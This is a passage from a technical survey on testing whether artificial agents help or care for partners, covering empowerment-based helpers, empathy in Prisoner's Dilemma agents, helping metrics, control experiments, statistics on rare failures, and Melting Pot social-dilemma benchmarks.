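An actor that widens its partner's options does not need to know that the partner wants water, but it does need a way to measure those options. For example, the partner might be in a corridor of five squares, on the second from the left, with a door between the second and third. On each turn the partner can step left, step right or stay. If it steps into a wall or closed door, it remains where it is.

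Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three measures. Discrete choice is the count of reachable states described earlier. Entropic choice also takes probabilities into account:

entropic choice = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s),

where P(s) is the probability that the partner is in state s after n steps. It is high when the partner could end up in many places with similar probability. Immediate choice is the same calculation applied to the partner's next action, which makes it much cheaper to compute.

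Empowerment measures how much the partner's actions can affect what happens next, taking the maximum over all ways of choosing those actions. In a deterministic environment, it equals log₂ of the number of different states the partner can bring about. The table below gives the results for the corridor, looking two steps ahead except for immediate choice.

| Measure | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
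| Discrete choice, partner moves at random | 2 | 4 |
| Entropic choice, partner moves at random | 0.99 bits | 1.89 bits |
| Entropic choice, partner always steps right | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Immediate choice, partner moves at random | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits |

An actor rewarded for the partner's empowerment has a reason to open the door whatever the partner's habits, but an actor rewarded for entropic choice has none if the partner always steps right, even when the water is on that side. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the partner prefers better actions but sometimes takes others. Immediate choice also gives no reward for opening the door, because it counts each action as leading to a different state, even though stepping right at a closed door has the same result as staying put.

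An actor can estimate choice by watching which states follow which, but to calculate empowerment it needs a simulator to try out the partner's actions. The actor also has to exclude its own movements from the estimate of the partner's choice, or it could increase the variety of future states by moving around. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore calculate the partner's choice with the actor's actions held fixed.

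They expect this to help because of a theorem about optimal behaviour. In environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions favour actions that keep more future states available. So if the actor knows nothing about the partner's goal, giving the partner more options will probably help, though this is not guaranteed.

### Helpers that widen options

Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained a partner to fetch an apple, then froze its policy and trained an actor that was rewarded only for how much choice the partner had. In one grid, a door between the partner and the apple stayed open only while the actor stood on a switch. Actors that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future went to the switch and stayed there, while actors that did neither left the partner shut in.

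In a foraging game, the two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. An actor rewarded for its partner's immediate choice, and not for apples, learned to help about as well as an actor trained on the partner's own reward. A partner waiting beside an apple for help has only one sensible action, so its immediate choice is low. Its choice rises once the apple is gone and it can pick among others. In a game of tag, three actors rewarded for their partner's immediate choice learned to intercept the agents chasing it, and protected it better than actors trained on its own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because choice changes at every step, while the partner's reward changes mainly when a chaser catches it.

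The actors in these two games had more information than they would if the partner's goals were unknown. The program calculated immediate choice directly from the partner's policy to keep estimation errors out of the results. The partner had been trained to get apples or to escape, so its policy already reflected its goals.

Another experiment is closer to the case of the battery and the water. Each turn, the actor received one unit of each of three resources to distribute between two partners, each of which disliked one resource. When the actor distributed them at random, 34% of the partners' attempts to consume a resource failed. This fell to about 8% when the actor was trained on the partners' failures, and to 7–8% when it maximised their choice. Giving a partner something it never consumes adds nothing to the variety of its future, so the actor had a reason to send each resource to a partner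 that used it. The actor learned the partners' tastes from their behaviour, much as EMOTE does.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds empowerment to a robot's ordinary reward and compares this method with inferring the human's goal. In one simulation, heavy blocks trap a simulated human on a grid. The robot can move the blocks but does not know where the human wants to go. The table shows how often the human reached the goal in 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

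| What the robot does | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

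Inference was faster when the list of candidates was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the robot sometimes put a block on the true goal. The human then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence, and the trial timed out at 1,000 steps. The averages leave out these failures, so they overstate how fast inference was.

Calculating empowerment takes too long for work with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a simpler measure of how much the possible final states vary. When volunteers tried to land a simulated spacecraft, an assistant using this measure raised their success rate by making the craft more stable and therefore easier to steer.

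### More options can mean less welfare

Keeping a partner's options open does not always meet its most urgent need, such as water when it is thirsty. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that the helper in their dead-end grid stopped blocking the partner's way to its apple only when it looked further ahead. Within twelve steps, a partner in the corridor could reach every square in the grid, so blocking the entrance could only reduce the number of squares it could reach.

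But how far ahead the actor should look depends on the method and the grid. When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du's method in the same worlds, the actor opened the door only when it looked two to five steps ahead, and left the corridor clear only when it looked one or two steps ahead. The original setting of ten steps failed both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the simplified measure also includes some of the actor's own empowerment. A designer who didn't know about the apple couldn't tell that a setting had failed, yet the method is meant for cases where the other agent's goal is unknown.

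Making the actor look further ahead is a poor remedy for slow harms. In Yoshida and Man's grid, the partner starved after about 333 steps. If a partner burned energy that fast but could walk freely, eating would not change which squares it could reach in the next 12 steps until it was nearly dead. An actor that counts those squares would have no reason to feed it before then.

Rewarding an actor for increasing its partner's immediate choice could even encourage direct harm. The partner in the foraging game chose more evenly between actions when their expected rewards were closer together. If the same kind of partner saw a single jug of water, it would head for the jug, and its immediate choice would be low. If the actor poured the water away, the partner would have no reason to prefer any direction, and its immediate choice would rise towards the maximum. This flaw couldn't show up in the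 foraging game, because removing an apple required both agents and rewarded the partner.

Even when an actor does give its partner more options, it can do so at someone else's expense, as happened to the bystanders in Yang's grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that their objective carries no guarantee and propose adding it to ordinary rewards. Du and colleagues suggest combining help that widens options with goal inference, so that a robot that has blocked the human's goal could notice that the human is stuck and move the block. Using both seems better, because an actor that knows its partner needs water should bring water, and should widen options only when it doesn't know what its partner needs.

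### Knowing what the partner will do

Even when an actor knows what its partner wants, it may not know how the partner will behave. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* studies this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, in which selfish partners exploited caring ones. The two agents choose at the same time. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent is given the other's payoffs but has to infer the other's habits, including how readily it cooperates, how far it returns favours and how much it cares.

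Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions by minimising expected free energy, which here combines expected payoffs with the value of learning about the partner. Apart from that value, the actor scores an action by

(1 − k) × (own expected payoff) + k × (partner's expected payoff),

where the designer fixes k between 0 and 1. A k of 0.5 corresponds to a coupling weight w of 1.

If the partner is certain to cooperate, the actor loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3, so cooperating is worthwhile when k is above 2/5. If the partner is certain to defect, the actor loses 1 point and the partner gains 4, so k only has to be above 1/5. Cooperating with a defector therefore requires less concern for the partner than cooperating with a cooperator does. This explains why the caring agents were so easy to exploit, even when they predicted their partner's defections almost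 perfectly.

Between two equally caring agents that could infer each other's habits, mutual cooperation rose from about 20% of rounds at a k of 0.3 to 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5. The paper concludes that predicting a partner does not replace valuing its welfare. Pairs with k at 0 never cooperated with each other, whether or not they could infer their partner's habits, while pairs with k at 0.6 that could infer them cooperated in 95% of rounds.

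However, the agents in that comparison planned only one round ahead. In a single round, defecting always earns a selfish agent more, so no prediction could have given it a reason to cooperate. The paper also tested longer plans against tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats the other player's last move. With k at 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the actor's cooperation from 47% to 95%. The payoffs imply that even a wholly selfish agent would cooperate here. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, the selfish agent gets 3 + 5 = 8 points over two rounds by cooperating and then defecting, and at most 6 by defecting first. If it replans every round, it will keep putting off the defection and cooperate throughout.

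The paper acknowledges that patient self-interest may produce some of the behavior it attributes to concern. To protect caring agents from exploitation, it proposes lowering k when the partner turns out to be selfish, but does not test this. An actor with that rule would be harder to exploit, but its help would depend on how the partner treated it, and an observer would find it harder to distinguish from a selfish agent that expects help in return.

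## Scoring the behaviour and ruling out other explanations

A selfish agent that expects repayment can give away as many meals as an agent that values its partner's welfare. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to record when each agent helped and what it gave up, then change the simulation so that only one of them still has a reason to help.

### What to record

The most useful score is the help rate in need, which is the share of turns when the actor fed the partner, out of all turns when the partner was hungry and the actor could have fed it. The experimenter should also calculate the same share for turns when the partner was full. The table shows why, using three imaginary actors in the EAT/PASS game. The figures are long-run averages per 1,000 turns, calculated from the game's rules.

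| Actor | Meals passed | Passes when partner is hungry | Passes when partner is full | Turns on which partner is hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes when it sees that the partner is hungry | 91 | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Passes every third turn | 333 | 66% | 30% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin each turn | 500 | 50% | 50% | 9% |

A count of meals ranks the coin-tosser first, although it ignores its partner. The partner's condition doesn't identify the coin-tosser either, because the partner is hungry about equally often with all three actors. The actors differ in the gap between their two help rates, which is 100 percentage points for the actor that watches its partner and zero for the coin-tosser.

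The actor that passes every third turn has a gap of 36 points without looking at its partner. A partner is more likely to be hungry the longer it has gone without food, so regular feeding coincides with need more often than it would by chance. The experimenter can check for this by secretly feeding the partner between passes, or draining its energy, and seeing whether the actor changes when it next passes.

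In their food game, Yoshida and Man counted passes to a hungry partner without dividing by the number of turns on which the partner was hungry. The actor that was coupled to its partner but couldn't see the partner's energy scored about the same as the selfish actors. They attributed this to the partner being so well supplied that it rarely went hungry. For the grid, where energy is continuous, they plotted the partner's energy at each meal and found that the same kind of actor fed it at many different energy levels.

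Survival needs a separate figure for each agent. Delay before rescue is harder to summarise because some partners are never rescued. Sanyal counts the steps from the start of the partner's distress to the first transfer of food, and enters the full 18 steps of the game if no transfer happens. In that corridor, the delay is 9 steps with coupling and 18 without. In a world with chance events, averaging these delays would be misleading. Two rescues after 4 steps and two failures average 11 steps, the same as four rescues after 11 steps. It is better to report the share of partners rescued and, separately, the delay for those rescued.

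Sanyal measures the actor's loss as the fall from its starting energy to the lowest level it reaches during the game. This includes energy that the actor would have burned anyway. Comparing helping and non-helping actors avoids this problem. In the corridor, the helper ended with 0.14 less energy than the actor that ate the food itself.

Harm can be scored in the same way as help, as the number of harmful acts per opportunity. An opportunity is a step on which at least one available action would harm the partner and at least one would not. Suppose one robot strikes the cat in 4 of 5 encounters and another in 10 of 100. The first does less harm in total but strikes eight times as often per encounter. A robot might also keep its distance to avoid accidents, which the rate doesn't measure, so the experimenter should report the number of opportunities as well.

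### Raising the price of help

Researchers often measure an animal's motivation by how hard it will work for a reward. In one common procedure, the first reward takes 2 responses, the next takes 4, then 8, 16 and so on, until the animal gives up at its break point. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring an artificial agent's motivation to help in a similar way. HarvestBench, a later test for language models, also produces a price curve.

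In the EAT/PASS game, an actor that passes risks going hungry. As shown earlier, a full actor that plans one turn ahead feeds a hungry partner when w is greater than that risk. An experimenter can therefore estimate w by raising the risk for the actor alone until it stops passing. If the actor passes at a risk of 0.4 but eats at 0.6, its w lies between those values.

This reading is wrong if the actor plans further ahead, because a far-sighted actor needs much less coupling and so accepts a risk nearly ten times its w. With w at 0.05, it would keep passing until the risk was close to 0.5, and an experimenter using the one-turn rule would overestimate its concern almost tenfold. With w at 0.5, it would never stop, even if every pass were certain to leave it hungry for a turn.

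The actor also has to be able to observe that the risk has gone up. If the experimenter trains the actor at a risk of 0.1 and then freezes its policy, the actor may keep passing at 0.6 because its observations don't include the change. The test applies only while the actor is full, since a hungry actor follows a different rule. A partner that repays favours would raise the break point even of an actor with no concern for it. Break points also depend on the world, as Sanyal's two switch points show, so they are more useful for comparing actors in the same world than for measuring how much an actor cares in general.

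Mao and colleagues tried the method on trained agents. Their actor is a tall agent that can reach all the fruit and digest any of it. Its short partner can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick fruit from shrubs. All fruit looks the same to the tall agent, so the short one has to show which fruit it needs by trying to pick it. Mao and colleagues counted it as help if the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked and dropped that fruit, and the short agent ate it.

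To help, the tall agent had to cross a desert between the red fruit and the yellow, and it could not eat while crossing. The desert was up to 15 squares wide in training and up to 20 in the test, where most of the widths were new to the agents. The tall agent had a memory network and had trained on many widths, so it could adjust to a new one without further training.

Mao and colleagues gave the tall agent a penalty whenever its recent rewards were higher than its partner's. They trained three agents, with penalty weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the 0.75 agent consistently helped more than the 0.5 agent, while the 0.25 agent stopped helping as soon as there was any extra distance to cover.

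Mao and colleagues concluded nothing about the agents' motives, because an agent may ignore rising effort in everything it does. By their criteria, an agent acts morally only if it keeps helping when this takes more effort but gives up morally neutral activities when they do. An experimenter could, for example, measure how far the tall agent walks for something that benefits nobody else. Mao and colleagues did not run such a control, and they doubted that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent.

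The reward formula also raises doubt about whether entering the desert was a real sacrifice. The tall agent's tally of recent rewards fades by only 2.5% per step, so eating a fruit worth 1 point raises the tally by 1 at first, by 0.975 a step later, by 0.951 the step after that, and so on. If the agent stays ahead of its partner throughout, these amounts add up to 40. Even at the lowest penalty weight, 0.25, the agent then loses 10 points for a gain of 1, before discounting. Under the published formula, an agent that is ahead does better not to eat, so it gives up nothing by spending that time in the desert. The penalty weight changes both how much the agent gains from helping and how much it loses, which makes the three curves hard to compare as measures of concern.

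### Rival explanations and how to test them

How much the actor gives up to help its partner measures how strongly it is motivated, but even a strong motive may not be concern for the partner. Each explanation below could account for an actor that reliably feeds its partner, and each predicts different behaviour when the experimenter changes the environment.

| Rival explanation | Change to make | Result if the rival is right |
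|---|---|---|
| The actor profits from a living partner | Let the game continue unchanged after the partner dies | Feeding stops |
| It expects favours in return | Use a partner that can never repay | Feeding stops |
| It has a habit of dispensing food | Make the food worthless to the partner, or remove the partner | Feeding continues |
| It is attracted to any object in that place | Put a lifeless object there that looks and moves like the partner | It feeds the object |
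| It has memorised the layout | Move the food and the partner to new positions | It goes to the old positions |
| It would help but lacks the skill | Reward or instruct it to help | It still fails |
| It wants relief from its own distress | Let it shut out the partner's signal | It shuts out the signal and stops feeding |

The tests in the first two rows work only if the actor keeps learning after the change or met both kinds of partner in training. If the experimenter freezes the policy, the actor may keep feeding its partner only because it can't learn that the reason for doing so has gone. Sanyal's design already rules out the first explanation. The last turn of a game of known length also helps test for repayment, since the partner can't return a favour after it.

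The test for habit comes from animal research. Mao and colleagues explain that an animal stops a purposeful action when its result loses value, but continues a habitual one. In a food game, the experimenter could replace the food with portions that contain no energy. The actor must be able to see that its partner stays hungry and have time to notice. If it still passes empty portions after that, it is probably following a habit. The experimenter could also remove the partner, which repeats de Waal's check with solitary capuchins.

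A simulation can use a lifeless substitute for the partner as a control, as the restrainer experiment used a toy rat. The substitute should match the partner in everything except having welfare to lose, or the actor may ignore it for a trivial reason such as its colour. Language models raise a similar problem. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how such models treat one another and found that some add protections for the subject when asked to write an experiment on another model. They point out that a model might do this from a general aversion to anything resembling harm rather than concern for the subject, so they claim to measure only "apparent" regard for welfare. An experimenter could test this explanation by keeping the alarming vocabulary and replacing the subject with something that plainly has no welfare, such as a spreadsheet.

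Memorising the layout is a particular risk in very small worlds. In Yoshida and Man's row of five cells, an agent could keep its partner alive by always moving back and forth between the two ends. Their coupled actor may have learned something more flexible, but an experimenter would have to swap the ends to find out. More test games in the same layout would not help.

Incompetence, unlike the other explanations, accounts for a failure to help. One way to test for it is to remove the conflict of interest and see whether the actor can do the job. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports such a check on language-model agents that had their own tasks and could also do favours for another agent. With 15 turns per task, they did favours at a rate of 86%. The rate fell to 43% with 8 turns and to zero with 4 turns, although at 4 turns they still completed 98% of their own tasks. When the researchers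 kept the 4-turn limit but told the agents to help when possible, the rate rose to 87%.

The agents had therefore been able to help within 4 turns. Most likely, they put their own tasks first when turns were scarce. If so, the fall from 86% to zero is the kind of curve Mao and colleagues had in mind, showing how helping declines as it leaves agents fewer turns for their own tasks. However, the instruction may also have drawn the agents' attention to the other agent. They may have overlooked its need before, rather than seeing it and deciding that it wasn't worth a turn. Telling them that the other agent has a problem, without asking them to do anything about it, would help tell these explanations apart.

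### Letting the actor look away

The last explanation in the table is the one Hobbes gave for his gift to the beggar, and Batson and his colleagues tested it on people in 1981. Each participant watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could then take her place. Participants with an easy escape had to watch only the first two of ten rounds if they declined, while the others had to watch all ten. The experimenters also varied empathy by describing Elaine's values and interests as either similar to the participant's or very different. Participants who felt little in common with Elaine usually left when they could, and helped much more often when they couldn't. Those who felt close to her usually helped in both cases.

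People who only wanted to stop feeling bad should have left when leaving was easy, so the result supports Batson's view that empathy produces a genuine wish to help. Critics have replied that leaving the room does not end the discomfort, because a participant can still picture what is happening to Elaine or feel guilty about it. A close resemblance between the two women might make both worse.

The designer of a simulation decides whether the actor remembers what it has seen, so a simulation can offer the actor a complete escape. Suppose the actor can close a shutter that blocks its view of the partner. In the version of the food game with facial expressions, the actor's drive depends partly on the energy it reads from the partner's expression. If the shutter replaces the expression with a blank that the actor reads as a well-fed partner, closing it immediately removes the partner's share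 of the drive.

Closing the shutter takes a turn, so it exposes the actor to the same 0.1 risk of going hungry as passing food does. But the actor has to close the shutter only once, while it has to pass food about every eleven turns. An actor that plans ahead should therefore close the shutter and let the partner starve.

The prediction reverses if the designer calculates the reward from the partner's real energy. The actor then gains nothing by closing the shutter, since the partner's hunger still lowers the actor's reward. It should even give up a little reward to keep the shutter open, because an actor that cannot see its partner has to pass food more often than the partner needs it. An experimenter would therefore check whether the actor closes the shutter when the partner is hungry, whether it keeps feeding the partner while the shutter is closed, and whether it reopens the shutter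 to check on the partner.

As before, ending the game when the partner dies could spoil the test. The actor must also learn what the shutter does, preferably with a neutral signal such as a lamp, before it meets a hungry partner. If it had already trained with both the shutter and the partner, its choice would show only what training had rewarded.

The test adds little for an agent whose objective is a known formula, because anyone who reads the code can predict the outcome. It would be more valuable for an agent whose objective nobody can read from the code, such as a language model or an actor that inferred its partner's rewards from behaviour.

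No published simulation appears to include an escape test, which needs an actor that can change its partner's signal. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the actor cannot shut off its partner's expression. Sanyal's experiment with false signals comes closest, but the experimenter changed the signal, not the actor.

### A benchmark with one food tile

Few researchers have combined reference agents, new layouts and a direct score for sharing in one test. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2025) did so in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, using a set of small grid worlds based on AI Safety Gridworlds. In one of these, Food Sharing, two agents move around a five-by-five area with a single food tile. The food never runs out, but only one agent can eat at a time. Each agent scores points for eating and loses points for being hungry and for moving. The program also rewards each agent for letting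 the other eat, by giving it a cooperation point whenever the other eats.

Pihlakas and Pyykkö use different sets of randomised layouts for training and testing, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. They also provide two reference agents that don't learn. One acts at random, and its score is roughly what to expect from an incompetent agent. The other follows hand-written rules, and its score is roughly the best to expect. They trained three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, for a million steps in each of 100 trials, then tested each trained agent for 400 steps. They also tested the language model GPT-4o-mini, but in only one trial.

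The table gives average scores per step from the July 2025 version of the paper. Where Pihlakas and Pyykkö tried several network designs, it gives the range. In the first solo world, more food is always better. In the second, an agent loses points for eating too much or too little.

| Agent | Alone, more food is better | Alone, must eat the right amount | Food Sharing, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
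| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −87.45 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −87.34 to −81.79 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −90.08 to −88.87 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | −92.33 to −92.29 | −89.35 to −88.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | 11.35 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 41.50 |

The trained agents did about as badly as the random one in Food Sharing, and PPO and A2C did slightly worse. The solo results suggest reasons other than greed or indifference to each other. A2C collected less food than the random agent even when it was alone and scored only on food, and an agent that can't feed itself will score badly in a shared world whether or not it cares about its partner.

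DQN, by contrast, when alone found food as well as the hand-written rules did. Its low score in Food Sharing could mean that one agent occupied the tile while the other starved, or that the two got in each other's way and neither ate much. The published score doesn't show which happened, because it adds together eating, hunger, movement and cooperation and then averages the total over both agents.

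A high cooperation score would not prove much either. An agent earns a point when its partner eats, whether it stepped off the tile for a hungry partner or never found the tile. To measure yielding, the program would have to count how often an agent on the tile had a hungry partner waiting beside it, and in what share of those cases it moved away. The paper also treats reward and score as the same function, so the agents probably received the cooperation points during training. In that case, an agent that yielded would have learned to earn points its designers attached to yielding.

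GPT-4o-mini's 11.35 is much better than the trained agents' scores, but it comes from a single trial. The model first played an episode with visible rewards, and it kept the record of that episode in its context during the test, when the rewards were hidden. It had failed in the solo world, which penalises overeating. Food Sharing has no such penalty, which may partly explain why the model did better there.

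Hand-written rules give a sensible upper reference only in a world they were written for. In another of the worlds, food regrows only if the agent doesn't eat it too quickly. The random agent scored 9.04 there and the hand-written rules 0.64, because the random agent took so long to find the food that the food had spread across the map by then.

### How many runs are enough

In early experiments with DQN, Pihlakas and Pyykkö sometimes saw an agent do very well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%. An average can hide such failures. If 19 partners survive for 2,000 steps and one dies after 20, the average is 1,901 steps, the same as if all 20 had died at step 1,901. Reporting the share of failed runs and the worst result distinguishes the two cases.

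Rare failures may also not turn up at all. If an actor harms its partner in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 20 independent runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The same reasoning gives the highest harm rate that a clean record leaves open. With n independent runs and no harm, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 20 runs, p is 0.139, so an actor that harmed its partner in none of them could still have a harm rate near 14%.

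| Runs without harm | Harm rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These limits matter because many experiments in this field are small. Yoshida and Man used 20 runs per condition, and Bussmann and colleagues used five for the robot and the cat. That is enough to detect a large difference between selfish and coupled actors, which both teams were looking for, but it cannot show that an actor is safe.

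The runs also have to be independent, and what counts as independent depends on the claim. If the claim is that a training method produces harmless actors, each run must train a new actor from new random weights. A thousand games with one trained actor give a good estimate of how often that actor does harm, but they count as only one result for the method. Similarly, Sanyal's 64 identical repetitions don't show how often an actor would help in a slightly different corridor.

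A run is also weak evidence of care if the actor had no chance to do harm. When opportunities are rare, the experimenter can create them, for instance by starting each game with the cat beside the robot. This finds failures with far fewer runs, but the harm rate applies only to those situations and will be higher than in ordinary play.

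## Testing with unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot and other social dilemmas

In most of the experiments so far, the actor met the same kind of partner in testing as in training. An actor that reliably feeds such a partner may have only adapted to that partner's habits, and might let a stranger starve. Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, tests learning agents with co-players they have never met. Many of its games are social dilemmas, in which an agent can gain at the others' expense.

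### The payoffs of a social dilemma

In the simplest social dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

T > R > P > S.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the following payoffs, with the actor's listed first in each cell.

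| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Actor cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.2, 1.2 |
| Actor defects | 1.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting earns the actor 0.2 points more than cooperating, while cooperating raises the partner's payoff by 1.2 points. Two defectors therefore each end up 1 point worse off than two cooperators. By the earlier rule for a coupling weight w, the actor should cooperate once w exceeds 0.2/1.2, or one sixth.

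Researchers also use the term "social dilemma" for two milder games. In the Stag Hunt, R is greater than T, so an actor that trusts its partner to cooperate should cooperate too, and defects only for fear that its partner will defect. In the Snowdrift game, S is greater than P, so clearing a snow-blocked road alone is better than leaving it blocked, but each player would rather the other did the work.

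In a sequential social dilemma, agents move around a world and cooperate or defect over many steps. No single action amounts to cooperating, so researchers compare whole policies. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but a player has to leave the orchard to clean. At any given moment, a player therefore does better to stay and eat while someone else cleans.

In Commons Harvest, agents can destroy their food supply by overeating. An eaten apple grows back with probability 0.025 per step if at least three other apples remain within two squares, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains, and never if none do. The average wait is therefore 40, 200 or 1,000 steps. An agent alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the game is nearly over. When other agents are present, it has a reason to take that apple earlier, because they may eat it first.

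These games test care less directly than a food game does. An agent that lets the river fill with pollution, or strips a patch bare, loses future meals along with everyone else, so a selfish agent that plans ahead can show some of the same restraint as one that cares about others.

### How Melting Pot tests agents

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced the suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They separate the physical world, called the substrate, from the agents that live in it. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population, a fixed set of co-players that the agents under test never meet in training. The test has four steps:

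1. The researcher trains a group of agents on the substrate, by any method and for as long as they like.
2. The researcher freezes the agents' policies. An agent with a memory can still adjust to what it sees during a game, but it cannot learn from one game to the next.
3. Some of these agents, called the focal agents, enter a scenario, and background co-players fill the remaining places.
4. The program averages the focal agents' total rewards.

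With m focal agents, the score is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) / m,

where each R is one focal agent's total reward. The background players' rewards do not count.

When focal agents are in the majority, the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. When they are in the minority, it usually tests whether they can learn the customs of the group they have joined. Leibo and colleagues also included a test without strangers, in which copies of a single agent fill every place, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

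*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Clean Up has nine scenarios. In one, three focal agents join four altruists that spend much of their time cleaning and never react if the focal agents only eat. In another, three free riders join four focal agents, which have to do all the cleaning. A third adds one newcomer that cleans only while at least two others are cleaning.

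To compare games with different point scales, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on that scenario for its own reward. Rescaling can make agents look better than they are. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent had a high rescaled score, although none had learned to cooperate. In a cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of a skilled partner.

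Agapiou and colleagues tested standard learning algorithms and prosocial versions of them, in which agents shared their rewards during training so that each maximised the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the standard, selfish ones. Sharing makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions led to reward, and an idle agent still gets a share. But in Clean Up only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random, and they also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two forms of Commons Harvest.

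### The games closest to care

In Daycare, one agent is a parent that can reach and eat every fruit, and the other is a child that needs help. They resemble the tall and short agents in Mao and colleagues' desert experiment. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps. The parent gets no reward for eating until the child returns.

This rule gives even a selfish parent a reason to help. If the child never finds food by itself, a parent that ignores it can eat for 200 steps out of every 300, or two thirds of the time. A parent that spends h steps on one delivery every 200 steps can eat for (200 − h)/200 of the time, which is more than two thirds as long as h is below about 67. When the parent is the only focal agent, the score doesn't include what the child eats, so a parent that brings one fruit every 200 steps, just enough to prevent tantrums,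 will score higher than one that brings more. To make Daycare a better test of care, a designer could let the parent keep its reward during tantrums and record the child's meals.

In three other games, one player's choice directly changes another's reward. In Coins, each coin matches the colour of one of the two players. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In Gift Refinements, a player can consume a token for 1 point or give it to another player, who receives three tokens worth 1 point each. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the player that eats it, while a blue one gives 3 points, divided among the other players.

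The actor faces roughly the same choice in all three games. It can give up 1 point to leave others 3 points better off, and should do so if w is above one third. In Coins, the 3 points are the 2-point penalty the partner avoids plus the 1 point it gets for the coin, assuming it would have picked the coin up. The mushroom game is slightly more complicated because a player that eats a blue mushroom cannot move for ten steps, and what the players eat affects what grows back.

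In one Gift Refinements scenario, the actor's co-players never give anything, which makes it similar to the test for repayment in the previous section. A gift here is among the clearest cases of help in the suite, since the actor loses a point and can expect nothing back. Agapiou and colleagues describe such gifts as a waste of time, which is correct if the aim is a high focal score.

### A high score from exploiting a partner

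In one Coins scenario, the partner takes only coins of its own colour and never retaliates. Suppose 100 coins appear, 50 of each colour, and the players collect all of them. If both players try to collect the same coins, each gets half.

| What the players do | Actor's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both take only their own colour | 50 | 50 |
| Actor takes every colour, partner only its own | 75 | −25 |
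| Actor takes only its own colour, partner every colour | −25 | 75 |
| Both take every colour | 0 | 0 |

An actor that spares this partner's coins scores 50, and one that takes them scores 75. Taking the coins therefore gives a higher focal score, even though it leaves the partner 75 points worse off and halves the combined total. Agapiou and colleagues say that the focal agent maximises its score here by ignoring colour.

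Both Melting Pot papers suggest a secondary score that would detect this, the average return of the background population. An experimenter could run the scenario once with the actor and once with an idle agent instead, then compare the partner's totals. The partner gets 50 with an idle agent or one that leaves the partner's coins alone, and −25 with an exploiter. A high background score is not evidence of care, however, because an agent can get one just by staying out of the way, as the random agent in the cooking game might.

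Other scenarios in Coins have partners that retaliate. The harshest do so after the actor takes a single coin of the wrong colour, and the actor earns more with these partners by sparing their coins. An experimenter could compare how the same frozen actor behaves with partners that retaliate and partners that don't. A selfish actor that recognises its partner would spare coins only when the partner retaliates, while one with enough concern would always spare them. An actor that spared coins out of habit would pass too, so the experimenter would also need the controls for habit described earlier.

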